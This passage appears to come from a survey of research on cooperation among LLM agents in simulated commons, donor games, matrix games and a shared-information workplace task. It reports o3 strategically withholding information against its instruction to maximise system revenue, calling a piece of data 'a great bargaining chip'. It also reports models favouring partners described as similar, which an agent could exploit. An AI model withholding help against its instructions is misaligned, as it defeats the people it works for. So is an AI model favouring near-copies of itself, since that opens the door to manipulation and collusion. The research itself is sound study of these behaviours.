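Piatti and colleagues added an openly selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months. They told the newcomer in its prompt that it only wanted money and didn't care if the fish ran out. Across the three scenarios, the share of runs that survived fell from 53 to 33 percent. The whole drop came from the pasture and pollution scenarios, where no group survived. In the fishery, every group still lasted the full year, and in one run they describe, the newcomer reduced its catch after talking with the others. The experiment shows that a selfish goal can lead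 to collapse, but not that selfishness caused the earlier failures. The researchers also changed the original four agents' prompts to say that they cared about their village.

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents how they felt about one another. The prompt gave each pair a score from −1 to 1 for attitude, trust or influence, and every agent could see all the scores. The researchers rated each condition on a 100-point scale that combined survival, catch, equality and restraint. In three-agent groups, GPT-4.1 scored 81 to 82 points higher when all relationships were positive than when all were negative. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 37 to 38 points. Qwen-3-32B's results were less consistent, and the direction of the effect was uncertain in two of its three comparisons.

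GPT-4.1 had the same regrowth rule in both conditions, so an inability to work out regrowth can't explain such a large change. The hostile agents may have wanted to outdo the others or expected them to overfish. Friendly relationships did not make GPT-4.1 much more careful than usual, since its score in five-agent groups with positive relationships was close to its score with no relationships mentioned.

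Even describing the agents' relationships as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with a prompt that didn't mention relationships. The score also depended on which agents the prompt connected, although all agents could still talk to each other. When the prompt said that certain pairs of Llama agents followed each other's proposals, the score rose by 41 points if those pairs formed a chain and by 0.3 points if they formed a tree. Each arrangement was run five times, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

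A stated aim can also determine whether an agent gives up its place in the group. In a separate experiment, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would permanently remove them from a lake too small to feed everyone. They voted for their own removal 34 percent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and a note telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Selfish behavior in these simulations may therefore result more from a model's instructions than from the model itself.

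### Failing to agree

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four models that had survived more than 10 percent of their runs, the share of catches above the sustainable level rose by 22 percentage points. The researchers conclude that communication is critical, but average survival time fell by only about one month, which could be due to chance. In the fishery, all four models lasted at least as long without discussion as with it. In the pollution scenario, GPT-4o's survival time fell from 9.2 to 2.4 months, while Claude 3 Opus's rose from 1.0 to 3.8.

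Agents can sometimes settle on a limit without talking. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with different labels play GovSim without discussion. The researchers varied only the instructions on how to reason. The table gives average survival in months over 50 games per scenario.

| Reasoning instruction | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
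| Choose the most useful action | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Predict the others' actions, then respond | 7.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Infer the others' intentions, then respond | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Work out how the group should divide the task | 11.9 | 8.6 | 10.1 |

Yuan and colleagues argue that predicting other agents' behavior backfires, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The results only partly support this: agents that inferred others' intentions did worse than agents that made no predictions, but agents that predicted others' actions did slightly better on average.

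The most successful instruction told agents to divide anything that one agent's use takes away from the rest. It may have worked by encouraging restraint as well as by giving them a common plan. When the researchers removed the part about whether the agents' roles already divide the work, average survival fell from 10.2 to 7.0 months. They attribute the drop to agents dividing up the entire stock, the same mistake GPT-4o-mini made, so a group can agree on a limit and still set it too high.

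Rehm's study tested whether binding rules help when discussion is not enough. In one version, agents could write laws, such as a cap on catches, as short computer programs and adopt them by majority vote. With a lake that could feed everyone, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5 percent without laws to 75 percent with them, although the evidence weakens after a correction for the number of comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most, from no successful runs out of five to four. Its agents could talk in both versions, so the failures without laws may have come partly from having no way to enforce a limit. But the prompt for writing laws also repeated the regrowth rule, and that reminder could have helped on its own. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, with one successful run instead of three.

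### The limits of testing identical copies

If five copies of a model each choose to catch 10 tons, they will preserve the lake without any agreement, and none of them will have to recover from another's mistake. Curvo and colleagues tested this by putting different models in the same fishery.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 12.0 |
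| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 1.0 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 12.0 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 3.7 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo had identical survival rates in self-play, but their survival rates diverged completely when each group included one GPT-4o-mini agent. In both groups, GPT-4o-mini took too much at first and cut back after the others objected.

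A single large catch may explain why that was not always enough. If four agents take 10 tons and one takes 20, the second month starts with 80 tons. If all five then keep taking 10 each, the stock falls to 60, then 20, and runs out in the fourth month, close to the 3.7 months that the GPT-4-turbo group lasted. To keep the stock at 80 tons, the agents have to cut their catch to 8 tons each, and the DeepSeek-V3 group averaged 8.0 tons per agent per month. GPT-4-turbo may have treated 10 tons as a fixed rule, while DeepSeek-V3 adjusted to the smaller stock.

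GovSim agents also have identical roles and rights, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out. That study adds an agent with the formal right to take everything left in the pool. Agents at work often have unequal powers, for instance when one controls the budget, and survival among agents with equal powers doesn't test how a model would use such a power or respond to another agent that has it.

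### Comparison with matrix games

Too few models have been tested in both GovSim and matrix games to compare their rankings usefully. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 played several of the early matrix games, but they all used up the GovSim resource almost immediately under the usual prompt, so they can't be ranked by survival. The closest matches are two pairs of models that have the same names but may be different releases.

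| Model | Cooperation in matrix games | Shared fishery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% (Li and Shirado) | Lasted in all runs (Curvo and colleagues) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% (Li and Shirado) | Lasted in all runs (Curvo and colleagues) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% (Affonso) | Lasted in 60% of runs (Rehm) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% (Affonso) | Lasted in no runs (Rehm) |

The two Claude models rank in the same order in both settings, but with only two models the order could easily match by chance, and they faced different partners in Affonso's games.

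GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were at opposite extremes in the prisoner's dilemma but equally successful at preserving the lake. DeepSeek-V3 could have had the same aims in both games. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma lasted one round, so defecting always earned more. In GovSim, agents were prompted to seek long-term income, and an agent could earn six times as much by preserving the lake all year as by taking a fifth of it in the first month. A selfish agent that plans ahead and expects its partners to do the same could therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma and conserve fish in GovSim.

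## The donor game and other studies of changing partners and generations

A GovSim group keeps the same members for as long as the resource lasts. Deployed agents may rarely meet the same partner twice, and companies will replace the ones that perform badly. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, built both features into a donor game. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The results therefore describe past models, but they still show how a population can reach a level of cooperation that a short two-player game would not suggest.

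### One generation of the donor game

Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each. In every round, the program pairs them up and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor gives up any amount it chooses, and the recipient gets twice that. Each donor becomes a recipient in the next round, and each recipient becomes a donor. A generation plays 12 rounds, but the agents don't know this, so they can't plan to stop giving at the end.

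Before playing, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, which it sees again whenever it is the donor. The donor also learns what share of resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the agent who received that donation had given away in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

Suppose a donor and a recipient each have 10 units. The donor gives 5, and the recipient receives double that amount. The donor now has 5 and the recipient has 20, so their total has risen from 20 to 25. In the next round, an agent with 20 units gives half to an agent with 5. They end up with 10 and 25, and their total rises from 25 to 35. Every donation leaves the donor poorer at first and pays off only if later donors reward it.

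If all agents give the same share *d* in every round, next round's donors will hold what they had as recipients plus 2*d* times what this round's donors held. Next round's recipients will hold the 1 − *d* that this round's donors kept. Repeating this for 12 rounds gives these averages:

| Share donated every round | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 44% | 238 |
| 50% | 394 |
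| 54% | 554 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by average final resources. Because donations compound, a small difference in generosity between two models can produce a large difference in resources. A population that gives 54 percent ends up with more than twice as much as one that gives 44 percent.

The researchers wanted agents to rely on reputation, so they designed the pairings to prevent any two agents from meeting twice. But with 12 agents and 12 rounds, some pairs must meet again, because each agent has only 11 possible partners, or six if roles always alternate. Even so, donors can rarely repay a particular agent for an earlier gift, because they see so little of a recipient's past.

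### Ten generations of three models

After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. All 12 then start again with 10 units. Vallinder and Hughes ran this ten-generation process five times per model.

Average resources rose over the generations only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's fell in all five runs, although the drop was tiny in absolute terms because its agents gave so little to begin with. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved for a while and then fell sharply. The agents' strategies changed in the same direction as their resources. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open by donating 40 percent of its resources, and one in the tenth generation planned to open with 62 percent. The corresponding GPT-4o agents planned 20 and 6 percent.

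Claude's average combines three populations that became cooperative with two that did not. First-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 percent on average in the three cooperative runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population is bound to end in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. The evidence is weak, because the two least generous of five runs would also be the two that failed by chance one time in ten.

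The rules the agents wrote make a threshold plausible, though. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to give more if the recipient had donated over 50 percent and less if under 50 percent, but never below 10 percent. If twelve agents follow this rule and open at 45 percent, they will all see donations below 50 percent and keep cutting their own until they reach the minimum. If they open at 55 percent, they will all see donations above 50 percent and keep raising their own. New agents then inherit strategies from whichever population they join.

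Testing only the first generation would miss most of this divergence. Suppose two populations both start out giving 50 percent and end the first generation with about 394 units per agent. If one rises to 80 percent over the next nine generations and the other falls to 20, the first ends with 5,413 units per agent and the second with 37.

### Why generosity rose

The rise in Claude's donations could have come from selection, if generous agents attracted more donations and so survived more often. In the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect as quite weak. Alternatively, Claude may tend to make advice more generous when it rewrites it, which would raise donations even if survivors were picked at random. Consistent with this, new Claude agents were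 often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

If selection explains the effect, Claude agents may keep free-riders in check wherever they can see how others behave, but if rewriting explains it, the effect may disappear in a company that writes its agents' instructions itself. The donor game had no control to separate the two explanations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a later study of agents under selection, includes a neutral condition for this purpose, in which strategies pass between generations without selection.

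In another version, a donor could spend some of its own units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Claude's average resources rose, GPT-4o's barely changed, and Gemini's fell substantially because its agents punished in 14 percent of encounters. The Claude agents punished in 0.06 percent, or about four of the roughly 7,200 encounters in five runs. So few punishments can hardly have had much direct effect on behavior. The threat of punishment may have been enough to raise Claude's resources, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, but Claude's runs also varied so much that part of the increase could be due to chance.

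Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern. But showing donors only one step of the recipient's history weakened the rise in Claude's donations and eliminated the slight rise in Gemini's, which suggests that these agents made some use of how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved.

### Selection within groups and between them

Keeping the best-scoring half of a group rewards agents for outscoring their neighbors, which works against giving because a gift raises a neighbor's score. Huynh and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated shared-pool game, where copying the highest earners within a single group favored the model that contributed least.

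Selection can favor cooperation if whole groups compete. Suppose two groups of four play a public goods game in which each player starts with 10 points and the pot is doubled and split equally. In one group, everybody contributes everything and ends up with 20 points. In the other, one player contributes everything and ends up with 5 points, while the three free-riders end up with 15. Across both groups, the five contributors average 17 points and the three free-riders average 15. If players copy successful strategies from the whole population, contributing will spread, even though it would die out in the mixed group on its own.

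This depends on some groups being much more cooperative than others, which is far more likely when groups are small. If half of a population cooperates and groups form at random, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperators, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and colleagues, 2026), strategies written by language models competed over many generations in a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a game in which the group had to avert a collective loss. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate all three games and earnings collapsed. In groups of four, selection between groups allowed some cooperation to survive in the public goods and shared-resource games, but not in the collective-loss game. A company that tests its agents in groups of four and then deploys them in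 groups of dozens could therefore see a very different outcome from the same strategies.

Rivalry between teams may also change how agents treat their own teammates. According to the theory of super-additive cooperation, repeated contact and competition between groups support cooperation more strongly together than separately. Tonini and Galke (2025) designed a large prisoner's dilemma tournament for language models around this theory. An ordinary match has no teammates or rival team, so it can't show how a model responds to either.

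### Populations of written strategies

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate?* (Willis et al., 2025) introduced the method that Zúñiga Bolívar later applied to newer models. Models write strategies with an assigned attitude, and the strategies compete until one attitude has taken over. With equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, the newer models' results were much like those of the older ones. The other starting conditions are more informative. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when the models wrote their strategies from the basic prompt. "Errors" means each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

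| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| If earnings had no effect | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

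The last row shows how often aggression would take over by chance. When eight of the 12 agents start out aggressive, that is two thirds of runs, so a rate of 60 percent means selection slightly disfavored aggression. Only the two Gemini models' aggressive agents took over more often than chance, and only with errors and a different prompt. Those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash took over in 77 percent of runs when the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, and in 73 percent when the model revised its own strategies.

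Without errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative agents took over in 47 percent of runs even when only two of the 12 agents started out cooperative. Neither of the other attitudes took over as often. Its aggressive strategies earned only 1 point a round against each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 1.9 against aggressive ones. Errors make it harder to benefit from cooperation, because an accidental defection can provoke retaliation.

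The starting mix and the error rate mattered more than the choice of model. Aggressive agents took over in 2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs under the mildest conditions and 60 percent under the harshest, while the six models never differed by more than 54 points under the same conditions, and usually by far less. The two error-free columns use the same strategies. When programs never change, the starting mix and a full table of what each strategy earns against every other are enough to forecast the population. A single average cooperation rate omits most of that information.

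Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that model generation may explain why GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the newer models, whereas GPT-4o came last in the donor game. The older models' results suggest that the difference comes from the type of experiment instead. With the basic prompt and an equal start, cooperative agents took over about as often for ChatGPT-4o as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude was far ahead in the donor game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with their neighbors in a network while their prompts evolved, and cooperation lasted through 100 generations in English, French and Hindi. Those agents could reciprocate a neighbor's cooperation directly, which players in the donor game rarely could.

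### Four ways to support cooperation

In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every model played with every other. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma, and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it also takes $2 from the other, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2.

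In single rounds, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time, with or without reasoning. Because the models were instructed to maximize their own points, this shows that they can competently follow a selfish goal, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without one. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of these games. It had cooperated in 95 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemma.

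The researchers then changed the rules around each game:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners every round and see what those partners did recently. In an extended version, they also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a program choose for them. They know its rules in advance, for example that it cooperates if everyone has delegated to it and defects otherwise.
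- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each does.

A contract can remove the dilemma. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, as it is with any transfer above 1 point. The models had to propose such terms themselves, vote on the proposals and, for contracts, accept the winner.

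In the scores below, 0 is the payoff when all players defect and 1 is the payoff when all players cooperate. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more than average became more common.

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, extended history | 0.23 | not tested |
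| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection worsened the result in the single-round game and improved it in the other three settings where the researchers applied it. When the game is repeated, models that cooperate with each other and retaliate against defectors earn the most, so they replace the rest. Selecting for individual payoff can therefore eliminate cooperation or make it universal, depending on the rules.

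Changing partners cut the score roughly in half, even though players could see each other's records. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record yet, and defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned reciprocity when the partner stayed the same, but not when partners changed. Longer histories had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the donor game, but extra history didn't help these models. The difference between the two reputation scores is small compared with their margins of error, so it isn't strong evidence that the extra history did harm.

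The models' order changed as well:

| Model | Repetition | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.71, where −1 would mean a complete reversal. With only six models and wide margins of error, this could be due to chance. The scores also measure earnings, which depend on other players' behavior as well as the model's own. Still, they don't support the idea that a model that does well with a steady partner will also do well among strangers.

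### Telling agents how similar they are

When one company's model powers many agents, those agents will often meet copies or near-copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, with a prompt that stated how similar the two players were, from 0 to 100 percent. When the prompt omitted this, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time.

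Six of these eight, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, from never at 0 percent to always above a point between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 percent of its answers when the stated similarity was 80 percent, but it went back to defecting at higher levels. The ninth model, GPT-4o, chose roughly at random at every level. Each rate comes from only ten answers.

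Philosophers have long disagreed about whether similarity is a good reason to cooperate. According to causal decision theory, a player should consider only the effects of its choice, which do not include the other player's choice. Evidential decision theory holds that a player should also treat its choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. In many of their explanations, the models followed the evidential approach. They took the similarity score as the probability *s* that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other would defect otherwise. With *CoopEval*'s payoffs, cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50 percent. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, defecting earns *s* + 3(1 − *s*) on average, and the threshold rises to 75 percent.

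Similarity encouraged cooperation much less in a public goods game with more than two players, though contributing can be just as worthwhile there. With *CoopEval*'s three-player payoffs, a player who contributes loses half a point but gains half a point for each of the other two who also contributes. If the player expects each of them to match its contribution with probability *s* and otherwise contribute nothing, contributing brings an average gain when *s* is above 50 percent, as before. The models may have more difficulty applying this reasoning to several players at once, or may be less inclined to rely on it.

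Kundu and colleagues also replaced the bare number with scores based on how the models had answered questions about topics such as morality, science and personality. The topic made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and some models cooperated after reading only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated one another as highly similar. An agent that wants to exploit these models might therefore only have to claim that it resembles them.

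### What a two-player result leaves out

A model that always cooperates gets a perfect cooperation rate in a two-player test, but it can weaken others' cooperation in a population that relies on reputation, because it also rewards free-riders.

In a simplified donor game, the donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gets 2. A share *u* of the population gives to everyone, and the rest give only to recipients in good standing. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, an agent in good standing gives up 1 point and receives 2, for a gain of 1. A free-rider gives up nothing and receives 2 only from the indiscriminate givers, for an average gain of 2*u*. Free-riders therefore earn more once *u* is above 50 percent. Until free-riders appear, indiscriminate and selective givers earn the same, so selection does not keep *u* below that level.

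An agent that gives selectively damages its own reputation by refusing a free-rider if every refusal counts against it. Vallinder and Hughes point out that stable cooperation of this kind requires justified punishment, meaning that an agent who refuses a free-rider stays in good standing. Agents therefore have to know whom a partner refused as well as how often. A two-player game has no third party, so it can't test whether a model distinguishes justified refusals from unjustified ones. The poor results with changing partners in *CoopEval* suggest that the models tested there mostly didn't make this distinction.

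## Acting through conversation and tools

In a matrix game, the researcher lists the moves and a program carries out whichever one the player names. An agent at work has no such list, so to help a colleague it has to notice that it can help, decide to do so, and then do it, for example by sending the right file to the right recipient. If any step fails, the colleague doesn't get the file, so a researcher who counts only completed acts of help can't tell whether the agent was unwilling or confused.

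Two hypothetical agents could help equally often but differ in how willing they are to help. The first notices 70 percent of its chances to help, is willing to help in 90 percent of those cases, and succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts, so it helps in 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50 percent, of all cases. The second notices every chance and never makes a mistake but is willing to help only half the time, so it also helps in 50 percent of cases. In a game that spells out both moves, the first would cooperate 90 percent of the time and the second 50 percent. The game would measure their willingness correctly but wrongly predict that the first agent helps much more often.

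### Helping at no cost

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a setting in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists which agents hold which pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit.

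An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, and its revenue depends only on the tasks it submits. Sending therefore has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, so a selfish agent has no direct reason to withhold a piece, whereas it would have a reason to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's prompt also includes instructions to maximize the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others, so an agent that follows its instructions should always send.

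The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, because the pieces gradually spread among the agents.

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of this perfect-play score, while o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model, reached 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable of the eight models in the study, did best with 79 percent. Yadav and colleagues measured general capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The correlation between these scores and task performance was 0.16. Eight models are too few to support their conclusion that capability does not predict cooperation. The 95 percent confidence interval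 for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

The difference between o3 and o3-mini is better established. It remained large when the researchers shortened the task to 10 rounds, extended it to 30, or doubled the number of agents.

### Separating unwillingness from incompetence

To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the necessary requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. The researchers interpret a low score in this version as unwillingness to share. In the other, a program truthfully answered every request, so a low score indicates trouble with requesting or submitting. They also tried adding an explicit protocol to the prompt and giving agents a bonus for sharing. All scores below are percentages of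 perfect play.

| Model | Basic version | Requests automated | Answers automated | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
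| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The basic score can be a misleading measure of cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished few tasks, but its score rose to 86 percent once a program made the requests. The model therefore shared when asked, and its low basic score came mostly from failing to ask for what it needed.

By contrast, o3 seems to have withheld information. It did almost perfectly when a program answered its requests, but did not improve when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of the private notes that agents wrote each round for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39 percent of o3's notes and in none by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

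Bargaining can help an agent if the other agents bargain too, because it may then be able to trade a piece that someone wants for help with its own tasks. So withholding may have had an indirect benefit, even though it went against the instruction to maximize the system's revenue.

Unwillingness explains only part of o3's poor result. In the basic version, it submitted 45 percent of the tasks for which it already held all four pieces. Submitting the rest would have raised its total from 34 tasks to about 77 without more sharing.

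The evidence of unwillingness is weakest for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when a program took over the requests, although this should have made the agents' work easier. It still answered 77 percent of requests in that version, but it submitted only 61 percent of the tasks it could have finished. Only 0.1 percent of its notes contained phrases about withholding, even though the notes came from runs in which it averaged just 27 tasks. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini, in which case its low score reflects limited competence rather than unwillingness.

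### Which remedies worked

The protocol instructed agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks immediately. The bonus paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent, a tenth of the value of a finished task. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks, while the protocol raised it to 63. GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Neither much helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared readily.

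Yadav and colleagues treat the protocol as a fix for incompetence and the bonus as a fix for unwillingness. But they first classify GPT-5 Mini as unwilling, then describe its improvement under the protocol as help for a model with limited competence. The protocol instructs agents to send what others request, so it could also change the behavior of a competent agent that would otherwise have bargained. An improvement under the protocol therefore doesn't show whether the agent had been incompetent or unwilling.

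As a third remedy, the researchers hid from each agent the other agents' revenues, public notices and its own earlier notes. Output rose by 29 percent for o3-mini and 49 percent for GPT-5 Mini, perhaps because a list of everyone's earnings encourages rivalry. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 percent, which could be chance. The researchers removed all three things at once, so it is unclear which mattered.

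Results from a small team may not hold for a larger one. When the team grew from 10 agents to 20, the number of tasks possible with perfect play roughly doubled to 400, but DeepSeek-R1 finished about 82, compared with 84 in the smaller team. Each agent in the larger team had more messages to deal with and more partners to choose from.

DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-round games, yet it reached 82 percent of perfect play here once it had a protocol. A model that defects when cooperating would lower its score can still be useful to others when helping them doesn't. The prisoner's dilemma offers no way to help without losing points, so its results can't distinguish such a model from one that would withhold help in both cases.

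### Talking before choosing

Discussion had no consistent effect on survival in GovSim, but a single word can greatly increase cooperation when players mainly need to coordinate. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four play a stag hunt with and without the chance to send a one-word message first. In groups made up of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, messaging raised cooperation from 0 to 48.3 percent.

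In a stag hunt, a promise to hunt the stag can be useful even if nobody enforces it, because a player who believes it wants to join in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player could promise to cooperate and then defect. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test messages in their public goods game, so their result is weak evidence about communication where players have a reason to lie.

In groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, the cooperation rate was 52 percent without messages and 50 percent with them, but the average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.0 and stopped varying. The messages helped these players coordinate their choices, an improvement the cooperation rate did not reflect.

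Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a series of games. Agents first played short prisoner's dilemmas with two and then four players, then a three-round public goods game. The final test was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from the record of play, and the researchers added them to the agents' prompts for the next stage.

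| Games before the final test | Average payoff in the final test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | |
| Three-round public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All the games, in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| All the games, in the planned order | 153.6 | −27.4% |

With about 30 trials per condition, the smallest drop could be due to chance, but the largest is too big for that. One DeepSeek-V3 agent justified defecting in the first round of the final test by citing a lesson from the four-player prisoner's dilemma. The lessons suited the short games because defection is the equilibrium there. The agents then applied those lessons in a longer game with punishment, where groups without lessons contributed and earned more.

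An agent with a memory could make the same mistake by carrying a sensible habit from one task into another where it does harm. But the experiment doesn't show that games always teach defection, because the planned order began with games that reward defection and another model wrote the lessons. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that starting with coordination games or using human-written lessons might have changed the result.

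### Unfamiliar scenes and partners

The 2024 Concordia contest, in which 25 teams submitted agents, tested cooperation in conversations with no fixed list of moves (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Each agent described its intended actions in ordinary language, and a Game Master, the part of the simulation that controls events, determined the results.

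The contest had five kinds of scenes:

- Friends choose a pub together, although they prefer different ones.
- Merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Reality show contestants discuss and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

Teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organizers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios, with different places, times and numbers of players, and with partners the teams had not seen. In some, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and had to withstand a few outsiders. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the group's habits. The best agents also faced one another.

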